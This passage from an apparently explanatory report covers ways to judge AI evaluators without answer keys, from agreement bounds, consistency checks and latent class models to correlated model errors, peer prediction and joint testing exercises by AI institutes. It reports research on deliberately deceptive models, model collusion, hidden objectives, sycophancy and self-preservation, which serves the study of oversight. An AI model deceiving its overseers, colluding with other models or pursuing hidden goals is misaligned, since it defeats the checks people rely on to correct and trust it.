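Finally, the team should run several methods on both the planted cases and some natural ones, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely they agree:

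ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose the best of six methods on planted cases comes last on natural ones, and the other five each move up one place. Then Σ*d*² is 30 and ρ is 0.14, although those five methods kept their order. The method that dropped to last was probably detecting traces of the planting. With six methods, a correlation of 0.77 or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the team should publish both rankings along with the coefficient.

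## What agreement and consistency show without an answer key

Proxy tasks and models with planted behaviours provide answers, but not about the team's thousand arguments. The team can also learn a little from the arguments themselves by having several judges assess them and comparing the verdicts.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges label each argument either sound or fatally flawed, and they disagree on 30% of the arguments. Exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one judge is wrong on 15% or more of all the arguments. This holds however the judges make their errors, as long as every argument has one correct verdict.

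If *d* is the share of arguments on which they disagree and *b* is the share on which both are wrong, their error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ satisfy

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*

The team can observe *d* but not *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 70% here. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the errors but no useful maximum, because two judges who never disagree may both be wrong every time.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The user first sets a minimum accuracy for every judge. A program then goes through the possible answer keys, grouped by how many items have each correct answer, and calculates how many items each judge could have got right. If no key would let all the judges meet the requirement, at least one of them fails it, and the alarm is triggered. For two judges who disagree on 30% of items,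 a requirement of 90% accuracy triggers the alarm because it allows their error rates to total at most 20%. A requirement of 85% allows a total of 30%, so it does not trigger the alarm.

The alarm never goes off falsely if the items have correct answers, but Corrada-Emmanuel's example contains a mistake. It uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which graders choose the better of two chatbots' replies or declare a tie. GPT-4 chose model A 5 times, model B 10 times and a tie 10 times. A panel of the benchmark's authors chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two graders cannot both be more than 50% right on all three kinds of comparison. But if the panel's grades are the answer key, the panel is always right, and GPT-4 is right on 3 of the 4 comparisons that A won, 10 of the 18 that B won and all 3 ties, which is above 50% each time. With the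 published counts, an alarm would be justified only if graders had to be right on more than two thirds of each kind.

This suggests a quick check for users of the method. If every other judge scores above the requirement when one judge's verdicts are used as the answer key, the method should not raise an alarm.

An alarm doesn't show which judge is wrong, and it may instead mean that some questions have no correct answer. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because judges who all make the same mistakes never trigger one.

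### Checking a method against itself

A team with only one judge can reword each argument without changing the correct verdict, then compare the judge's verdicts on the two wordings. If the verdicts differ for 12% of the arguments, the judge's error rate averaged over both wordings is at least 6% because, as with two judges, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied such checks to chess, forecasting and legal decisions, where correct answers are hard to obtain. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to their criminal record. Each inconsistency shows that at least one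 answer is wrong, though not which one.

Passing such a check says much less. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on consistency because, according to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), truth has consistency properties that few other features are likely to share. For each question, let *p*⁺ be the probability that a probe gives to the version ending in "Yes" and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the version ending in "No". Training searches for the probe with the lowest average value of

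[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can score perfectly on this test by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe can set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe's outputs have nothing to do with truth.

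The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. These cues were probably more prominent than most natural ones, but the experiments show that a method can be consistent while detecting the wrong feature.

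Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many shared errors a consistency check can expose. They gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one. The share of claim pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a minimum for the false agreement rate, which is how often both models accept the false claim.

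Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The floor is 6%, which anyone can calculate without knowing which claims are true. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers look the same as those of two models that answered correctly.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Many answered "yes" too often, which produces contradictions and makes the floor look more useful than it is. After adjustment for this bias, the floor accounted for 30–78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, typically 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but only 2–11% could be proved false using the floor.

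Training a judge to be consistent makes consistency less useful as a check. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the floor accounted for 20% of the false agreement between probes trained on one claim in each pair, but only 5% between probes trained on both. The probes trained on both claims contradicted themselves less, so a larger share of their shared errors were consistent. A team should therefore not train a judge for consistency if it plans to use consistency as a test.

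The two claims must also be worded so that exactly one of them is true. "This experiment shows that the model is honest" and "This experiment shows that the model is dishonest" may both be false, so a judge can reject both without contradicting itself. The second claim should be "This experiment does not show that the model is honest".

### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

To get an accuracy estimate from agreement, the team has to make assumptions about the judges' errors. A latent class model treats the correct verdict on each argument as a hidden variable and looks for the accuracies that best explain the verdicts the team can see. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates. It works in a loop:

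1. Take the majority verdicts as a provisional answer key.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against that key.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, so that more accurate judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities as the new key, until the estimates stop changing.

Let π be the share of arguments that are flawed. Judge *j*'s sensitivity, Se*ⱼ*, is the probability that the judge flags a flawed argument, and the specificity, Sp*ⱼ*, is the probability that the judge passes a sound one. The probability that judges 1 and 2 say "flawed" and judge 3 says "sound" is then

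π Se₁ Se₂ (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) Sp₃

Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the judges' errors are conditionally independent. One judge's error must not make another's more likely, either among flawed arguments or among sound ones.

The data also have to contain enough information to determine the model's unknowns. *J* judges can produce 2*ᴶ* patterns of verdicts, which give 2*ᴶ* − 1 independent frequencies, and the model has 2*J* + 1 unknowns. With two judges there are three frequencies and five unknowns, so many different solutions fit the data. With three judges there are seven of each. With four there are 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves some information for checking the assumptions.

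S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns, namely four accuracies and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the errors must be conditionally independent. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* reports a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, whose researchers had planned to use live and slaughtered animals as the two populations. The observed prevalences were similar, so they merged the groups and relied partly on prior assumptions about one test's accuracy.

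The team could use published papers and first drafts as its two populations. The proportion with flaws would probably differ between them, but the flaws that remain in published papers are likely to be subtler, so the judges would not be equally accurate on both.

Even with enough frequencies, a second solution always fits equally well. It swaps "sound" and "flawed" throughout, which makes good judges look bad. As with the *TASTE* labels, the team needs an outside reason to believe that its judges do better than chance. With three judges, it also needs none of them to be guessing at random, because the other two would then provide too little data to separate their accuracies.

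### Three judges and a shared error

The calculation is simpler if each judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed arguments. Let *aᵢ* be judge *i*'s accuracy and *mᵢⱼ* the share of arguments on which judges *i* and *j* agree. If *vᵢ* = 2*aᵢ* − 1 and *cᵢⱼ* = 2*mᵢⱼ* − 1, the formula used earlier for label errors becomes *cᵢⱼ* = *vᵢvⱼ*. Combining the three pairs gives

*v*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

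Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of arguments, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *v*₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Without assuming independence, we can conclude much less from these data, for instance that at least one of judges 2 and 3 has an error rate of 19% or more.

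Suppose the judges are as accurate as before, but judges 2 and 3 learned statistics from the same faulty textbook. They are now wrong together on 12% of arguments, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent, and their agreement rises from 62% to 74%.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
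| 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The formula now ranks judge 2 first because judge 2 often agrees with both of the others. A team that chose its judge this way would pass over the best one. The team couldn't detect the error from the agreement rates, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly. The formula would give judge 2 an impossible accuracy of over 100% only if judges 2 and 3 agreed on more than about 83% of arguments.

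A fourth judge makes a check possible. If all errors are independent, then

*c*₁₂*c*₃₄ = *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ = *c*₁₄*c*₂₃

Suppose judge 4 is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others, and so agrees with judges 1, 2 and 3 on 70%, 65% and 60% of arguments. The first two products are 0.096 and the third is 0.192, so some judges must share errors. But two explanations fit all six agreement rates perfectly. In one, judges 2 and 3 share errors and the four accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%. In the other, judges 1 and 4 share errors and the accuracies are 78%, 92%, 78% and 68%. The team can choose between them only if it knows something about how the judges reach their verdicts.

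The check fails completely if all four judges share a source of error. Suppose each judge follows the prevailing opinion in the field, apart from independent slips, and that opinion is right about 80% of arguments. The three products are then equal. If judge 1 matches prevailing opinion 90% of the time, the model reports an accuracy of 90%, but the judge's real accuracy is 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The hidden variable in a latent class model is whatever best explains the agreement, which here is prevailing opinion. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a study of tests for campylobacter infection, states that the model defines infection statistically because nobody observes it directly.

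### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers use latent class models because many diseases, including tuberculosis and influenza, have no perfect test, and treating an imperfect test as perfect can cause serious errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 people, half of them infected. One test, modelled on growing bacteria from a patient's sample, correctly identified 65% of infected people and 99% of healthy people. If researchers treat this culture test as the gold standard, they count the infected people it misses as healthy, so when another test detects one of those infections, they count the result as a false positive. With these figures, a second test that correctly identifies 90% of healthy people would appear to identify only about 76%.

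A latent class model avoids this problem, but its estimates are also biased if it wrongly assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Tests for the same antibodies tend to fail on the same patients, and most tests detect severe infections more easily than mild ones. If all the tests' errors are positively correlated, the model overestimates their accuracy, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* points out. That study of a genetic test found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own data, so independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption.

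Keddie and colleagues relaxed the assumption by giving each simulated person a hidden characteristic, such as severity, that shifts the results of all related tests together. This reduced precision only slightly, and they recommend it even to researchers who are unsure whether their tests share errors. They also reanalysed data from 320 patients with fever in Thailand, who had four antibody tests and a culture test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated accuracies differed substantially depending on the kind of dependence included in the model.

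Researchers therefore need to know which tests share errors, but Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, report that this information is often unavailable. Common statistical signs of a poor fit do not reliably identify these tests. Okkaoglu and colleagues tried allowing for dependence between every pair of tests and shrinking the unimportant links towards zero. This worked reasonably well when only infected people's results were dependent, but the calculations often failed to converge when healthy people's results were also dependent.

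In medicine, biology can help identify which tests are likely to share errors. Three of the usual tests for tuberculosis in children look for bacteria, so all three are more likely to be positive in a child who carries many. A chest X-ray works differently, and researchers have treated its errors as independent of the others. A team with AI judges could similarly group them by developer, base model and training data before fitting a statistical model. Measurements of language models suggest that judges in different groups will often still share errors.

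### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

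Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with stronger ones may therefore make the judges less independent. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. Such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

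Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. This judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked stronger models down when they were right and it was wrong. It overstated accuracy most for models from its own company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar preference when judges had to decide without an answer key whether free-text answers were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% correct compared with 51%.

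Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they gave the same answer than independent models of equal accuracy would. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore does not remove favouritism if the two models tend to give the same answers.

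Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of language models loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

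independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, the figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Results were similar on two other datasets, except that the best single judge beat the panel. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

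These figures may be somewhat pessimistic. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. However, a test with pairs of chatbot replies also gave a figure equivalent to about two independent judges.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two judges accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

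*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.8%. The measured rate of false agreement was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of probe, it was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

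Even a different kind of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" that score work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they were told not to read the criteria too literally, which was that model's suspected weakness.

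Shared errors can also make a panel look better by the usual statistics. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a maximum for false agreement on film reviews. Actual false agreement exceeded this estimate for about two thirds of model pairs, because the method counted agreement on false claims as evidence that they were true.

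### Experts who can only rule answers out

A better way to use several judges is to ask each for something the others don't know. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can solve.

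Each question has *K* options, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out that option.

Suppose the system's accuracy is *A*. When the system is right, its answer never matches a ruled-out option. When it is wrong, its answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist has ruled out that particular one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of complementary labels that the system's answers avoid, then on average

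*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

Solving for *A* gives the estimator

*Â* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and 300 complementary labels, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The standard error is √((*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*), where *A* is the accuracy, *K* the number of options and *n* the number of labels. That comes to 5.2 percentage points, and the same number of ordinary labels would reduce it to 2.6. To match the precision of 100 ordinary labels, the team would need (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × 100 complementary ones, or about 386.

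The "yes" answers make the estimate more precise. If the team put 400 questions to randomly chosen specialists, it would expect about 100 ordinary labels and 300 complementary ones. Combining the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighted by their precision, gives a standard error of 3.4 points, about the same as 180 ordinary labels would give.

The estimator assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the researchers must assign the specialists at random. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they might reject only absurd options that no system would pick. The system would then avoid every ruled-out option, and its estimated accuracy would be 100% regardless of its real accuracy.

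The specialists must also be right, and the formula multiplies the effect of their errors. Suppose 2% of the complementary labels in the example rule out the correct answer. The system would then avoid 88.8% of the ruled-out options instead of 90%, and the estimate would drop from 70% to 66%. Errors that specialists share with the system raise the estimate instead, because a wrong answer from the system counts as correct when a specialist confirms it.

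Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, where they could compare its estimates with the true accuracy. They also used it to choose between designs for AI agents, and the agents improved without a full answer key.

Research arguments fit this scheme less well. The team could ask what kind of flaw an argument has, and a statistician could rule out a statistical one. But one of the options would have to be "no flaw", and nobody specialises in that. An expert could confirm it only by ruling out every kind of flaw, including kinds that no one has thought of. The method suits a narrower question better, such as which of four listed steps contains a known error.

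### Peer prediction

Someone who knows the answer to a hard question can often predict the mistakes of people who don't. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Asked how many full turns the smaller circle makes, most people say three, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is four because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. People who know the answer can guess that most others will say three, but people who say three are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four.

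One could therefore ask people both for their answers and for predictions of other people's answers, and trust those who predict better than others can predict them. But participants could cheat by making honest predictions and giving random answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid this by asking the participants only for answers. A separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions. The score for participant *s*'s answer, *Aₛ*, depends on how much it helps the expert predict participant *t*'s answer, *Aₜ*:

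log Pr(*Aₜ* | *Aₛ*) − log Pr(*Aₜ*)

If the expert gives *Aₜ* a probability of 20% before reading *Aₛ* and 40% afterwards, participant *s* scores log 2, or about 0.69. The final score is the average over all participants and experts. Like internal coherence maximization, the method rewards mutual predictability, but between different models' answers rather than one model's labels.

Qiu and colleagues give a classical theorem on when participants should be honest. It assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the participants' answers relate to each other. Under that assumption, no participant can expect a higher score by lying if all the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher expected score. Because people and models rarely share all their starting beliefs, Qiu and colleagues also prove a second theorem for participants and experts whose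 beliefs vary. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy if both groups are large and represent the same population.

In their main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and could not have judged the answers itself. In another test, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

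The training experiment used four copies of one model and instructed only one to deceive, so truthful answers could be used to predict other truthful answers. The theorems assume that participants do not collude, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a problem that needs more research. Models with similar training might also tell the same lie without communicating.

Peer prediction can also reward a misconception that honest participants share. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that another reviewer will call an argument sound. The expert raises this to 80% after reading a verdict of "sound" based on a common mistake, and lowers it to 40% after reading a correct explanation of the flaw. If the other reviewer makes the same mistake and says "sound", the mistaken verdict scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the correct one scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The theorems allow this because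 they concern the average reward for reporting beliefs honestly, not whether those beliefs are true. Before using peer prediction on its thousand arguments, the team could test it on problems like the rolling circle, where the team knows the answer and most participants get it wrong.

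## Repeating a test across laboratories

A team can run all the tests described so far by itself, but its choices of prompt, software and scoring rules affect every result. To find out how much those choices matter, it can ask other teams to repeat a test and compare the results, much as national laboratories do in key comparisons.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrologists distinguish two kinds of agreement between repeated measurements. Repeatability is agreement when the same team measures the same thing again after a short time, with the same procedure and equipment. Reproducibility is agreement when different teams measure it, usually with their own equipment in their own laboratories. (Machine learning researchers often use "reproducibility" more narrowly, for rerunning published code and getting the published result.)

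Suppose four teams apply the same elicitation method to the same questions and the same model, which nobody changes during the test. Each team runs the method three times. The teams' mean accuracies are 61, 68, 74 and 65%. Within each team, the runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, called the repeatability standard deviation, *s*ᵣ. A team working alone would report a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points.

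The four means average 67% and have a standard deviation of 5.48 points. A little of this scatter is run-to-run variation, so we subtract that to get the between-team standard deviation:

*s*_L = √(5.48² − 2²/3) ≈ 5.4

A single run by a new team would vary for both reasons. Its standard deviation, the reproducibility standard deviation, is

*s*_R = √(*s*_L² + *s*ᵣ²) ≈ 5.7

The third team's result of 74% is six of that team's standard errors above the average. If only that team had published, readers would have had no reason to expect another team to get 61%.

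The overall average has a standard error of 2.7 points. Increasing the number of runs to a hundred per team would barely reduce it, but having twelve teams do one run each, for the same total of twelve runs, would reduce it to about 1.6. Four teams are also too few to estimate *s*_L well. If teams' results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for *s*_L is about 3 to 20 points. With fifteen teams and the same scatter, it would be about 4 to 9 points.

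Comparing two methods takes fewer teams if every team tries both. Suppose a second method scores 64, 74, 79 and 68% in the same four teams, so its average is 4.25 points higher than the first method's. If different teams had tested each method, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.3 points. But the differences within the teams are 3, 6, 5 and 3 points, which gives a standard error of about 0.8, because whatever raises or lowers both of a team's scores cancels out. This works only if a team's set-up affects both methods about equally.

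The average, 67%, is a reasonable estimate of what a typical user of the method would get. If the goal is to find out what the model can do, the highest score, 74%, is the most informative result, because a poor prompt can hide an ability but seldom creates one. The highest of several scores tends to be partly luck, though, so the team that obtained it should rerun its exact set-up on new questions.

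### Three institutes test one model

Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) have run several joint AI testing exercises since 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They chose familiar public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about the testing process.

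On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

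The British and American institutes reported errors of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These match the usual standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 questions. That standard error does not include differences between the institutes' set-ups.

The correction fixed a real fault, but it also illustrates the danger Birge described. The institutes looked for faults because their scores disagreed. If all three programs had cut off long answers in the same way, the scores might have agreed at around 90%. The institutes published the original score beside the corrected one, which lets readers see how much of the final agreement came from debugging.

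The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Institute | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United States | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

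The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated errors. Here the dark uncertainty has a known source, since the American institute had spent extra time optimising its prompt. The network's remedy was to report the distribution of scores across prompting strategies. It also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

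### The exercises of 2025

The network's next exercise tested two open models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia independently repeated those in Japanese and Mandarin in slightly different computing environments. Most of the published results come from one run per language, after checks with three runs in English and two in Japanese.

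Annotators from the participating institutes also checked an AI judge's verdicts and disagreed with them most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see which model had written each response and the judge's verdict, and recommended hiding both. If annotators tend to defer to the judge, the true disagreement rate is higher than the published figure.

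In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the organisers moved the AI judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. This time the models acted as agents with software tools, which made their behaviour harder to judge. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. For example, when agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the annotators counted this as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it.

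These ranges do not show how much a judge's accuracy varies between languages, because the annotators varied too. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, possibly because of the judges, the translations or stricter annotators. Having two institutes annotate the same sample in each language would help separate these explanations. The organisers did something similar in English, where Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations.

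According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members ran a separate part of the exercise on hacking skills: the EU's AI Office, Britain and Australia. They gave two open models 119 tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. After running a common baseline, each institute varied different settings, such as the prompt, the available tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This shows how much individual settings matter, but not how far apart the institutes' results would be if each chose all its own settings.

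The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate, while most of the settings had little effect. Repeated attempts at the same task often gave different results. On one benchmark, one model had both successes and failures among its ten attempts on 45 of the 79 tasks. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some failures were repeatable because the tasks were faulty. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts. In a failed attempt that the researchers examined, the agent couldn't download a file that was available in an ordinary browser. Another task misnamed the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory that used the same tasks could get the same low scores, so agreement between laboratories would not have exposed the faults. Seah and colleagues found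 them by searching and reading transcripts.

### Two institutes build the same test separately

In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes came closer to an interlaboratory comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office and customer-service tasks in which an agent had to handle confidential information. Each institute designed six of the tasks. Both then ran all twelve, ten times each, on the same three models. They shared the scoring criteria and the judge model, but built their testing software independently.

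Model B met at least 99.6% of the safety criteria on Singapore's six tasks in both laboratories. But 58% of its runs on those tasks had no safety or correctness errors in Singapore's laboratory, compared with 35% in Korea's. With 60 runs in each laboratory, this difference is about 2.6 standard errors.

The ranking of the models also changed. The table gives the share of correctness criteria each model met on Korea's six tasks. Singapore left out 17 runs that reached its step limit, so the third column shows its scores with those runs counted as meeting no criteria.

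| Model | Singapore's published score | Singapore's score with excluded runs counted as failures | Korea's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 81.3% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 79.0% | 74.2% |

Model A came last in Singapore and first in Korea. Counting the excluded runs as failures brings Singapore's figures for models B and C much closer to Korea's and moves A ahead of C in Singapore. But it takes Singapore's figure for A further from Korea's, so the exclusion rule cannot fully explain the difference. The institutes also used different limits, different versions of some software tools and different ways for an agent to question the simulated user.

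Having every laboratory test every model is not enough when differences in set-up affect some models more than others. Two laboratories can then rank the same models differently, and without results from more laboratories, nobody can tell which ranking is more typical.

The results for AI judges were more encouraging in this exercise. Baek and colleagues broke each task into specific yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key. When people checked a tenth of the transcripts, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the third exercise, which measured agreement on whole tasks. Still, the judge and the people agreed on every criterion in 91.7% of the transcripts in Singapore's sample, which suggests an improvement, though the tasks were different.

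### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists the subjects, which included sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help the field develop best practices.

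According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

An outside team with different tests can find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss, and it has less reason to overlook them. But the exercise was not designed to measure reproducibility. If one company finds sycophancy in a model and the other does not, they may be defining sycophancy differently. To measure reproducibility, both companies would have to build the same test, run it on the same model, and compare their scores before discussing them.

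None of these exercises had several teams apply one alignment method, such as debate or contrast-consistent search, to the same model and questions, so they provide no estimate of *s*_R for such methods. The SQuAD2.0 comparison comes closest for elicitation, but it compared different prompts on an ordinary reading test. For oversight, the Singaporean and Korean institutes used the same judge model, but on different transcripts. In the 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated the same model for a hidden objective, but each chose its own techniques.

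### Running a comparison

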